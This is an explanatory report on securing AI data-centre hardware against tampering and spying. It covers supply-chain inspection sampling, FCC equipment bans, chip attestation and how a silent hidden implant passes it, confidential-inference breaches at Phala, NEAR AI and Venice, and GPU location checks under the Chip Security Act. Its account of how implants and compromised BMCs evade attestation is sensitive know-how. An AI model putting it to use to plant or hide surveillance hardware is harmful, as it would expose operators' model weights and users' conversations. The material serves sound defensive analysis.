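Apple has described a much more systematic process for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. When it announced the system in June 2024, Apple said it inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them during manufacturing. Staff then seal the server and activate a switch that detects tampering.

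When the server reaches the data centre, Apple checks it again before it handles requests. Several teams compare data from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. If the server passes, Apple issues a certificate for keys tied to that server's hardware. A user's device will not send data to a server without a valid certificate.

This process avoids several weaknesses of an ordinary acceptance test. Apple images every server, so detection does not depend on a random sample including an altered one. Several teams must agree, which would make it harder for a single dishonest employee to approve a modified server. A server that skips the inspection does not get the certificate it needs to receive user data.

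Few buyers could copy Apple's process in full. Apple designs the servers and their main chips, so it has the drawings and can put cameras on the production line. A company that buys NVIDIA racks depends on NVIDIA and the integrator for drawings and production-line access. It could still ask the integrator to photograph every tray before sealing it, and have its own staff photograph the trays again on arrival.

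Apple's account also describes its own process without testing how well it works, and gives no detection rate or number of servers that failed. The outside observer makes the account more credible, but customers cannot inspect the hardware themselves. The images cannot reveal a malicious circuit inside a chip that looks normal from the outside.

### How many servers to inspect

A buyer that cannot inspect every server has to decide how many to open. For a shipment of *N* servers, of which *K* are altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one altered server is

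1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance of choosing only clean servers.

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 servers in a shipment are altered. A buyer who inspects 50 at random has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one altered server, and must inspect about 260 to raise this to 95 per cent. If only one server is altered, inspecting 50 gives a 5 per cent chance of finding it, and the buyer must inspect 950 to reach 95 per cent.

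| Altered servers in 1,000 | 50 inspected | 260 inspected | 500 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 26% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 60% | 88% |
| 10 | 40% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

These figures hold only if inspectors never miss an implant. If they detect only half of the altered servers they examine, the chance of finding at least one of the 10 by inspecting 50 falls from 40 to about 22 per cent. The chance of finding the single altered server falls to 2.5 per cent. Inspecting more servers does not help if inspectors overlook a particular implant every time.

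Random sampling is a poor defence against a spy who knows which server will hold a company's most valuable model and alters only that one.

Using custody records to choose which servers to inspect can greatly improve the buyer's chance of finding a targeted one. If 40 of the 1,000 servers have gaps in their shipping records, and a targeted server has an 80 per cent chance of being among them, inspecting those 40 would find it 80 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a random 40. The 80 per cent is an assumption, and a spy with access to the shipping records could try to leave no gap. The buyer should therefore also inspect some randomly chosen servers, and choose them after delivery so that nobody in the supply chain can know in advance which ones will be inspected.

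An operator can also assign its most sensitive jobs to racks at random after the racks arrive. A spy who intercepted one shipment then cannot be sure of reaching the right data. The spy would have to alter more servers, which makes auditors more likely to find one by sampling.

### Banning parts by country of origin

Governments can avoid inspecting individual units by banning whole groups of suppliers. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises most electronic equipment that emits radio signals, keeps a "Covered List" of products it considers a national-security risk. The list began with particular companies, but it now also restricts entire categories of foreign-made technology, according to Badgi's *The FCC Covered List* (2026).

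One of these categories is power inverters, the subject of the disputed 2025 reports about hidden cellular radios. They matter to data centres that use solar panels or large batteries. On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) added network-connected inverters made in any foreign country, not just China. The restriction reflects dependence on foreign suppliers as well as fear of tampering, because the government agencies that assessed the security risk also objected to the lack of a secure American supply chain (FCC, 2026).

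The FCC's restriction on foreign-made inverters took effect immediately, but only for new models. Companies may continue to sell, import and use inverters that the FCC had already approved, according to DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) adds that a new foreign model may also be exempt if the defence or homeland-security department gives it conditional approval. The restriction does not protect a data centre that already has a suspicious inverter on its roof, so the data centre still has to inspect the device or disconnect its radio.

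The proposed ban on Chinese optical transceivers would affect AI racks more directly. On 4 August 2026, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a measure to stop imports of new models and hoped to introduce it that year. Its unnamed sources said the measure was meant to prevent data theft, malware and disruption, but that the government might change or abandon it. Schuman (2026), in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, found that analysts considered the danger valid but still hypothetical. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese transceiver was used to steal data from an American AI data centre.

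As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the FCC had published the draft ban or formally abandoned it, although some reports gave the impression that the threat had passed. In September, 권 (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, reported that the FCC's final equipment rules did not cover transceivers, to the relief of the industry. But those rules came from a different decision. *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, dates their adoption to 22 July, almost two weeks before Reuters reported the draft ban. The omission of transceivers from the rules therefore does not show that the FCC dropped the draft.

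The FCC's order of 22 July could still affect some transceivers. Under the order, the FCC refused to authorise any device containing "logic-bearing" components from a company on the Covered List if it would have refused the same device from that company (FCC, 2026). This closed a loophole that had let a restricted company's chips enter the country inside another company's product. The order took effect on 13 October (Pillsbury, 2026). The largest Chinese transceiver makers were not on the list, so the order did not exclude their products simply because they were Chinese.

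Excluding a supplier keeps its altered chips out of the rack, even those that X-rays would miss. Exclusion also applies to every unit, whereas inspecting 50 of 1,000 servers leaves 950 unexamined. If a buyer has good reason to distrust a manufacturer or the government that can give it orders, exclusion protects better than inspection against tampering at the factory.

A ban on Chinese parts does much less against tampering elsewhere. When the NSA added beacons to an order from a Chinese manufacturer, the equipment was altered by a different country from the one that made it. A ban would also not stop a data-centre technician from plugging in a device made outside China.

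A product's origin can be hard to establish too. Schuman notes that many transceiver makers outside China use Chinese components. Chinese companies also manufacture abroad. Innolight, which supplies about 27 per cent of the world's data-centre transceivers, has expanded in Thailand and Malaysia, and by 2025 its factories outside China could meet American demand, according to 华尔街见闻. A rule based on the place of manufacture might allow those products, which a rule based on the company's nationality would exclude. Many Chinese transceivers also contain signal-processing chips from the American companies Marvell and Broadcom.

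The label on the box may not show who made the hardware either. The router that VulnCheck bought from a New York company, for example, appeared to be Zbtlink hardware. A buyer who wants to exclude a supplier therefore needs a detailed bill of materials and has to inspect some of the hardware to check the list. According to Pillsbury, the FCC has asked for comments on a proposal to require such lists from manufacturers. The requirement could give buyers information that no one has to provide under CISA's voluntary framework.

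Cost is the main argument against a broad transceiver ban. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* that Chinese companies make about two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers, and that American cloud companies could end up paying for the restrictions. 华尔街见闻 puts the share at over 70 per cent for the fastest models, which AI data centres need most. Schuman reports that buyers worry more about whether enough alternatives exist at any price, and expects companies to stock up before a ban. Hurried buyers may turn to unfamiliar resellers, which would increase the risk of counterfeits like the Cisco switches.

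A narrower policy would be easier to justify on present evidence. An operator could keep transceivers from distrusted suppliers off links that carry unencrypted model weights or users' conversations, and inspect samples of the ones it uses on other links. Encrypting data before it reaches a transceiver would protect the contents regardless of the supplier.

NVIDIA and Broadcom are moving towards co-packaged optics, which put the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip. This would leave fewer plug-in modules that a spy could swap in a few seconds, but auditors could no longer remove suspicious optical parts and X-ray them separately. Replacing a distrusted optical supplier could also mean replacing the whole switch.

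## What can attestation prove about a part that never answers?

An X-ray can reveal an extra chip in a tray, but not what firmware a normal-looking chip is running. Attestation can help because the device signs a statement about its identity and firmware, which another party can check without opening the server. But this works only if the device responds to a request, and an implant's designer can build it not to respond.

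### From a factory key to a signed reply

Every attestation depends on a root of trust, the component whose key and first code the owner has to trust because nothing else checks them. It may be a separate security chip, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), or a small block of circuitry inside a larger chip. One such block, Caliptra, has a public design. Its specification, from CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware group, explains how a chip gets its key and records its firmware. In outline, attestation has six steps:

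1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a random secret in the chip. The chip derives a pair of keys from the secret and keeps the private one. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the public one.
2. When the device powers up, it runs a short program built permanently into the silicon. This program measures the next piece of firmware by calculating its hash, a short fingerprint that would change if even one bit of the firmware changed.
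3. The device records the measurement and only then runs that firmware, which measures the next piece before starting it. This continues until the device is fully running.
4. Another machine, the verifier, sends the device a fresh random number.
5. The device signs a reply that contains the number and the measurements.
6. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the measurements with reference values that the manufacturer has published.

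Altered firmware cannot hide its own measurement, because the device recorded it before the firmware ran. Many devices combine their measurements into a single running value:

new value = hash(old value, measurement of the next piece)

Later firmware can add to this value but cannot set it back. To hide an altered piece, an intruder would have to find further inputs that produce the expected value, which is impractical with a modern hash. Caliptra also calculates its signing key from the measurement of its own firmware. The key changes if someone alters that firmware or unlocks the chip's debugging functions.

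The random number prevents someone from recording a good reply, altering the firmware and then replaying the recording. The verifier also has to confirm that the device is authentic before it evaluates the measurements, as the Open Compute Project specifies, because correct measurements from another machine would prove nothing about the device being checked.

### Questioning the other parts of a server

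A host processor's attestation does not cover the firmware in a network card, which has its own processor and memory. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a common set of messages for querying such parts. The industry standards body DMTF wrote it, and ISO/IEC published it as an international standard, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*, in February 2026.

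DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) describes an exchange of messages between a requester and a responder. The requester first queries the responder's protocol version, capabilities and supported cryptographic methods. It can then fetch the responder's certificates, send a random challenge and request measurements. These messages can travel over several kinds of connection, including the slots that hold GPUs and network cards.

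A device under test normally sends nothing until a requester contacts it. SPDM lets a device report events on its own, but only to a requester that has already subscribed to them.

Much of SPDM is also optional. A device must respond to the opening requests for its version, capabilities and algorithms, but it doesn't have to support certificates, challenges or measurements. Even a device that reports measurements doesn't have to sign them. A buyer therefore can't tell from "SPDM support" on a data sheet whether the part can prove what it is running. NVIDIA's documentation for its network cards is more useful because it lists support for certificates, challenges and signed measurements, and describes a standard format for sharing reference values (NVIDIA, 2025).

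In many servers, the baseboard management controller (BMC) is a convenient requester because it is already connected to most of the other parts. A design document from OpenBMC, the open-source BMC firmware project, describes how a BMC could collect SPDM results and make them available to administrators remotely.

This is convenient but puts a lot of trust in a component with a poor security record. When NVIDIA's researchers took control of a BMC, they could change the host's startup settings and disable its secure boot. A compromised BMC that only forwards signed replies cannot forge them, because it doesn't have the other devices' keys. But if the BMC checks the replies itself and sends the operator only a list of passes, an intruder could make it report anything.

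It is safer to run the verifier on a separate machine, which chooses the random numbers and checks the signatures. The verifier should also start from the server's bill of materials, not the BMC's list of devices, because a compromised BMC could hide a device that fails attestation by leaving it off the list.

### What Caliptra adds

Chipmakers have long designed their own roots of trust, some of them proprietary. Caliptra's developers want manufacturers to put the same one in every important data-centre chip. Caliptra's hardware design and firmware are open source, so outsiders can look for mistakes or backdoors. CHIPS Alliance says it takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and starts in under 200 milliseconds, so a manufacturer can't easily object that it uses too much space or delays the server.

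Caliptra's main targets are host processors, GPUs, network cards and solid-state drives. Version 2.0, published in July 2025, adds BMCs, hard disks, memory modules and power supplies. This would help with AI racks, where a check limited to processors and GPUs leaves out many components that run firmware. Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. NVIDIA contributed to the specification. A buyer still has to ask which parts of a particular rack contain Caliptra, because these commitments don't specify that.

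Caliptra is a root of trust built into the processor, which CHIPS Alliance considers much harder to defeat than one in a separate chip. It warns that a reasonably skilled person with physical access can bypass a separate chip's checks. Caliptra 2.0 can also load firmware into the processor's internal memory, check that copy and run it from there. This leaves little opportunity to swap the firmware between the check and its use. Roughly that kind of swap let the counterfeit Cisco switches get past Cisco's startup check.

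A dishonest factory employee who copied a chip's secret could later impersonate that chip. Caliptra lets the new owner permanently add random data when the part arrives, which gives the chip a second identity key that the thief cannot calculate. The owner must register this key carefully, because a thief who intercepted the registration could substitute a false one. The protection also fails if someone extracts the added data later, for example while the part is away for repair.

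The Caliptra specification excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package. It also leaves the manufacturer to turn the design into silicon, so a buyer can read the source code but still has to trust that the chip matches it.

### Six passes and a hidden seventh device

Suppose a server has six listed devices, all of which support signed measurements, and one hidden device. The verifier has a reference value for each listed device. The table shows only the first four characters of each measurement, and the values are invented.

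| Device | Certificate | Measurement | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host processor | Valid | 3f9a | 3f9a | Pass |
| BMC | Valid | b204 | b204 | Pass |
| GPU | Valid | 71ce | 71ce | Pass |
| Network card | Valid | 0d58 | e6a3 | **Fail** |
| BlueField card | Valid | 95b7 | 95b7 | Pass |
| Solid-state drive | Valid | c41f | c41f | Pass |
| Hidden chip in a network socket | Never requested | None | None | No result |

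The network card's certificate is valid, so the card is genuine, but its firmware doesn't match the reference. Someone may have tampered with the firmware, or a technician may have installed a release missing from the verifier's list. The operator compares the measurement with the manufacturer's other releases and finds no match. Staff save a copy of the firmware as evidence, install a clean version and restart the card. The card passes, and the report now shows six passes out of six.

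The hidden chip is still copying traffic. It has no entry in the bill of materials, so the verifier never contacts it. It hasn't changed the network card's firmware, so the card's measurement is correct. The attestation report is therefore accurate and looks exactly like the report for a clean server.

The verifier can detect silence only from a part that is supposed to answer. It could raise an alarm if the solid-state drive stopped responding, but not when a chip that nobody knows about stays silent.

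Attestation tests parts that are already known. It can detect an extra part only if that part must identify itself or disturbs something the verifier measures.

### When attestation can expose an extra part

An extra card in an expansion slot might have to identify itself. The host processor normally detects the cards in its slots at startup, and an operator could configure the server to refuse any card without a valid certificate. A rogue card could then draw power from the slot but not exchange data with the host. This rule would also block legitimate older cards that do not support SPDM. If the operator exempts those cards, a spy could disguise a rogue card as one of them.

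An inventory check would miss Trammell Hudson's demonstration implant, which sat between a controller and its stored firmware, but the implant might disturb a measurement. If it changed the firmware on the way to a controller with a good internal root of trust, the measurement would be wrong and the controller would fail attestation.

SPDM can also help two parts set up an encrypted link. A presentation at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022) lists link encryption for expansion cards among the standards that build on SPDM. A device inserted into such a link can copy the encrypted data without disturbing anything, but the copy is of little use without the key, and any change the device makes to the data causes an error.

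Many monitoring devices can work without identifying themselves to the server or changing it. A splitter on an optical fibre, a current sensor around a GPU's power cable and a keystroke recorder on an administrator's keyboard would leave the server's attestation measurements unchanged. To find them, an auditor still needs light-level readings, a radio survey or a visual inspection of the cables.

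Even for a known part, passing attestation shows only that the device started with the firmware the manufacturer published, not that the firmware is harmless. If Zbtlink's routers had supported attestation, those with the ENDLESSDOORS program could have passed, because the program was in the company's own firmware files. An intruder who exploits a bug after startup may also leave the recorded measurements unchanged.

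### Limiting what a hidden device can read

Since attestation can't find every implant, operators also have to limit what an undetected one can read. Confidential computing does this by keeping data encrypted until it reaches a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how to use it for inference (running a trained AI model). The environment must prevent even the host's operating system from accessing its memory, disable debugging tools and produce a signed attestation of the code inside it.

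The customer's software requests the attestation before it sends a prompt. It checks that the hardware is genuine and that the code is the expected version, then encrypts the prompt with a key from the attestation. Only the protected environment can decrypt the prompt, and it encrypts the answer before sending it back. An altered network card or a chip in a network socket along the route would collect only the encrypted data and its size and timing.

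A similar exchange protects the model's weights, which stay encrypted in storage. A key server checks the attestation and sends the decryption key only if the environment passes. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system that decrypts the weights only inside the processor's protected memory, so a tap on the storage cable would be far less useful to a thief than one on an ordinary server.

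These protections can fail if the data leaves the protected environment. Host processors and GPUs are separate chips, so prompts and weights must cross a link between them. A GPU that supports confidential computing can receive them encrypted and decrypt them itself. Intel's TDX Connect, described in Intel's *Confidential Computing*, is meant to provide a secure channel to accelerators from any manufacturer. If the GPU does not support confidential computing, the host can restrict which software uses it, but the data crosses the link unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that this arrangement "is not airtight", and they do not cover the links between GPUs.

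Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design that accounts for these gaps. Much of the software that runs the model stays outside the trusted area, where engineers can change it often. A small trusted program decrypts the data, passes it to the accelerator and encrypts the result. It accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed and a secure build system has then signed. A separate server converts unencrypted prompts into tokens, so it needs equal protection. Anthropic described this as early research, not a finished service.

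| Position of the hidden device | With full protection | Where protection is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cable carrying users' traffic | Message sizes and timing | Prompts and answers, if the provider decrypts them too early |
| Storage cable | Transfer sizes and timing | Model weights |
| Link between processor and GPU | Transfer sizes and timing | Prompts, answers and weights |
| GPU power cable | Power patterns | The same power patterns |

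### How an outsider checks the certificates

Auditors need to check more than whether a signature is valid. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) recommends comparing the hardware's certificate with the published fingerprint of the provider's source code. Public logs should record which code ran and when, so that auditors can investigate past dates. Auditors then search for anything the host could change without altering the certificate, such as a setting that lets the protected program contact another server.

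To make that comparison, the auditor has to know that the running program came from the published source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. Several parties can then build it independently and compare fingerprints. Without this check, the provider could publish harmless source code and run a slightly different program.

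Miller describes incidents from late 2026 that show where such systems fail in practice. One involved Phala, a company that offers only confidential inference. An attacker first broke into its monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected environment. The server that leaked data was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller concludes that the protection should have prevented the leak if Phala had used it properly.

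At another provider, NEAR AI, the weakness was inside the protected environment, where the model-serving software had an administrative function without a password. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a second bug to reach that function and run malicious code. The certificate could have been accurate, because the vulnerable program was the one NEAR AI meant to run. Volunteer reviewers had noticed the missing password in August but missed the two flaws that made it exploitable.

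A third problem affected Venice, which resells confidential inference from other companies. The key for encrypting the model's answer was sent outside the encrypted part of the request, so anyone who controlled Venice's server could replace it with their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the relevant code, including one by Miller, had missed this. None of these failures involved a hidden chip, and an operator worried about spying should probably fix software flaws like these before paying for exotic hardware tests.

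Large companies' systems can be harder to check from outside. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute. The review covered the encrypted channels and Google's hardened AI chips but excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform. The ten consultants worked remotely, so they could not have found an extra chip on a board. *OpenPcc* (2026) adds that outsiders struggle to verify Google's promises because the software is closed and Google offers no compiled copy to inspect. It also criticises Anthropic's white paper for giving only a high-level overview with nothing to deploy.

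OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a few customers on 25 November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026). The service had no public price at the time. Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes its protected environments as independently verifiable. How much customers can verify will depend on whether they can inspect the code and reference values as well as the certificate.

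OpenAI also wants to check private conversations for misuse without showing them to staff. It planned to begin introducing a system for this, Private Safety Processing, in September, according to its *Our commitment to zero data retention*. Any such system has to read the conversations, so an auditor has to check its code as carefully as the model server's. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work in this area, lists software updates among the remaining challenges. Each update changes the measurements, so verifiers need new reference values, and somebody has to review the new code before approving those values.

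### Physical access and the manufacturers' limits

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users of confidential AI services still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and outside network operators, among others. Researchers with physical access to servers have undermined the guarantees of confidential computing. Chip manufacturers generally reply that such attacks fall outside their threat models, which list the attacks a product is meant to resist.

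The reply is fair as a description of what the companies sell. Confidential computing mainly protects against dishonest administrators, compromised operating systems and other customers on the same machine. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* warns that the guarantees vary with the hardware vendors' threat models. Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that need deep physical access among the risks the company has not fully eliminated.

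But this limit is a problem for anyone worried about implants, because adding a chip to a server requires physical access. Anthropic says it will rely on its computing providers for physical security while accelerators lack full support. Its paper with Pattern Labs also lists tampering before the hardware reaches the data centre as a risk. Encryption should still defeat a simple device that only copies a cable's traffic, but it protects less well against a well-funded team that can open the server and work on the processor or memory.

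### How many operators check?

No published survey appears to measure how many data-centre operators check attestation, or how many of their devices those checks cover. The available evidence is indirect and suggests that use is uneven.

Apple, Google and Meta run confidential AI services. Apple's devices check the server's certificate automatically, so many people rely on attestation without knowing it. Confidential services are much less common among independent AI hosts. Miller estimates that they handle at most 0.5 per cent of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day. That figure counts all use of confidential services, whether or not the customer checks the certificate.

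Miller found only one professional audit of the software behind Phala's, NEAR AI's and Venice's services, a 2025 review of a shared component. None of the confidential inference providers Miller knew of paid outsiders to report flaws in these systems.

Tests of GPU rental companies suggest that some neglect tasks easier than attestation. Nanos and colleagues found one provider with outdated network-card firmware and three other outdated components. On another provider's cluster, all the software was at least two years out of date. An operator that doesn't install current firmware is unlikely to compare firmware measurements with the manufacturer's latest reference values, although the testers didn't examine this directly. Their audit tool compares software versions with a list of safe ones. This check is useful, but it isn't attestation, because altered firmware can report a false version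 number.

A buyer can learn more by asking for the signed replies from its own rack. A rack built to NVIDIA's GB200 design has 72 GPUs, 36 host processors, 108 network cards and 71 BMCs. A complete report should account for at least 287 devices, not counting disks and switch chips, and name every device that cannot answer. If the report has only 18 entries, one for each compute tray, the operator has probably checked the host processors and little else.

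## How can authorised monitoring be told from spying?

An operator can use a GPU's signed reply to check the GPU's firmware, and a government could use the same kind of reply to check which country the GPU is in. American lawmakers want to require a location check for exported AI chips, and NVIDIA already offers software that sends readings from customers' GPUs to its own cloud service. Traffic from either could look like an implant's beacon in a firewall log.

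### Why anyone wants the hardware to report

The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but it has no routine way to find out where a chip goes after export. US agents have reportedly hidden trackers in suspicious shipments, but this method can cover only a few of them. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chair Brian Mast said the country needs confidence that the chips it exports do not reach the Chinese military.

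Manufacturers and operators have more ordinary reasons for monitoring. Operators want to find overheated GPUs quickly because they run slower, and idle ones because they bring in no revenue. NVIDIA also plans to use fault records from all its customers to predict which parts will fail.

These parties want nearly the same data that spyware collects. NVIDIA's monitoring agent and SPEAKINGSTONE, the hidden function that VulnCheck found in a router, both report a machine's model, firmware version and hardware address. An auditor could not tell from the messages alone which of them was spying.

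An operator outside the United States also has reason to dislike such reports, even honest ones, because a rival government could learn from them how many GPUs a site has and when it is training a model.

### Checking a location by network delay

A location check can limit how far away a chip could be by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light. An inspector uses a server at a known location to send the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Without the signature, a different machine close to the server could answer instead.

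Light in ordinary optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so

greatest possible distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server (5 milliseconds each way at 200 kilometres per millisecond, the speed of signals in ordinary optical fibre). It is probably much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign. A cautious inspector would allow for radio links and hollow-core fibre, which carry signals at up to 300 kilometres per millisecond, and put the limit at 1,500 kilometres.

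The delay in a chip's reply can rule out locations but cannot pinpoint the chip. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres away, or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. The same delay measured from Hanoi would prove very little, because Guangzhou is only about 800 kilometres away. The Chinese border is roughly 140 kilometres from Hanoi, so only a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds would show that the chip was on the Vietnamese side. Servers in several cities narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

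Network congestion can delay a chip's reply, so a slow reply is not evidence of smuggling. A chip in southern Malaysia, next to Singapore, might take 40 milliseconds to answer over a congested network. That delay allows a distance of up to 4,000 kilometres, which includes much of China. Inspectors should therefore repeat the check and use the fastest reply, which is the least affected by congestion and still cannot be faster than the distance allows.

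Developers have demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary that supports the proposed law. A demonstration on a few chips does not show how often the check would fail for honest customers with poor connections. The check also locates the chip's private key, so it reliably locates the chip only if nobody has copied the key.

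The check requires the operator to open a connection between a valuable machine and a server that someone else controls. A signature takes up only about 100 bytes, so the operator's firewall could allow one fixed-size reply to one address and block everything else. That would leave much less room for hidden data than a general telemetry connection.

### NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring service

NVIDIA announced its service, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and now offers it free to anyone who owns, operates or rents its data-centre GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the customer sets it up by creating an access token on NVIDIA's website, installing a program called an agent on each server, and using the token to enrol the server. The server's details appear on a web dashboard one to five minutes later. NVIDIA keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another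 period.

The customer can also stop the reports. NVIDIA's *Usage*, the agent's manual, describes a command that deletes the agent's credentials and the addresses it reports to, after which it sends nothing until someone enrols it again. Another command makes the agent write its readings to local files instead of sending them. The agent's source code is public, and NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only, meaning it cannot change the server's settings.

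The service also uses attestation to check the GPUs' firmware every day, with another NVIDIA service as the verifier. This check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It helps against third-party tampering, but it would not reassure a customer who suspects NVIDIA itself, because NVIDIA makes the GPU, publishes the expected values and runs the verifier.

NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the service could indicate which country a GPU is in. The two obvious ways to do this both depend on the customer's honesty. Customers can sort their machines into "compute zones" by data centre, state or country, but they do this by hand and could choose the wrong zone. The service could also use the public internet address, which doesn't depend on that choice but shows where the traffic joins the internet. If the customer sends the traffic through a relay in another country, the address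 will be the relay's.

A smuggler would have no reason to install the agent. When NVIDIA described the software, Tom's Hardware noted that an optional service may do little to stop smuggling. The two purposes of monitoring conflict mainly over whether it is optional. Customers can accept Fleet Intelligence because they can refuse it, but a government that wants to find smuggled chips would have to make monitoring mandatory.

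### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make checks on exported chips compulsory. As of 9 December 2026 it was close to becoming law but had not passed. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to let it be added to the annual defence bill with two other export-control measures (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the defence bill five days later. The House could vote on the bill that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

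The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass new export controls within days. Support grew after senators questioned Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, about chips diverted to China. NVIDIA had helped to defeat a similar measure the year before.

Under the version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to foreign countries within a year of the Act becoming law (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism must allow someone to verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic visits by auditors would count, so an exported chip would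 not necessarily have to send any signal. Chips that stayed in the United States would not need a mechanism under this version.

Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. Rehman also objects that the deadlines are too long. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms. The March version also lets the department study stronger mechanisms for two years and then take up to two more years to require them, so these might not arrive until four years after the Act passes.

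One provision would require the Commerce Department to set up a system for reporting any chip whose location the mechanism fails to confirm, including cases with signs of tampering. If the mechanism relies on a signal over the internet, a firewall that blocks all unapproved connections would stop it, and a well-protected data centre could look as if it held smuggled chips. The March version allows a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before a report is due, but an operator would still need to know the signal's exact destination and add it to the firewall's allowlist.

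The main industry group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA is a member. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview and quotes their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

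Foster's account is plausible but weak as evidence. He wants the bill to pass, NVIDIA put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. The two statements may also both be true, since NVIDIA's engineers may well be able to build a location check that nobody has yet tested on hundreds of thousands of chips in customers' data centres. The word "infeasible" is harder to defend, because the March version asks only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, and an auditor's visit is feasible.

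Cost to the government is not a serious obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates about $12 million of spending from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money. The estimate excludes spending by chipmakers and their customers.

Foster wants to go beyond location reporting. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now plans a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. Someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect, so the system would control chips rather than only report their location. A failed licence check could shut down a data centre, whereas a false location report might lead to an inquiry. Anyone who broke into the licensing system might be able to cause a shutdown deliberately.

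### China's accusation against the H20

Fear of this kind of control led to a public dispute over the H20, a less powerful GPU that NVIDIA had designed for China to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over what it called backdoor security risks in the chip. It told the company to explain them and submit supporting documents.

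The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly disclosed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Earlier that year, Foster had told Reuters that tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already built into NVIDIA's chips. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

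But that does not mean the chips were tracking anyone. A delay check needs a private key, a way to sign a message and a network connection, all of which modern AI servers have for other reasons. Somebody would still have to write the software that answers the location server.

NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. When it announced its fleet-monitoring software that December, NVIDIA added that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology or kill switches, which can disable a chip remotely.

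Neither side published conclusive technical evidence. The regulator's announcement included no captured traffic, no firmware analysis and no example of an H20 that someone had switched off from outside. NVIDIA gave its word and argued that such functions would be dangerous, but it did not offer an independent examination of the chip. Chinese companies had large numbers of H20s, so their engineers could have recorded a regular beacon without NVIDIA's help. The lack of any such recording is modest evidence against a beacon, but it is little evidence against a function that stays inactive until someone sends it a command.

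The agent's open-source code does not settle the dispute either, because the agent runs on the server's operating system and the accusation was about the GPU itself.

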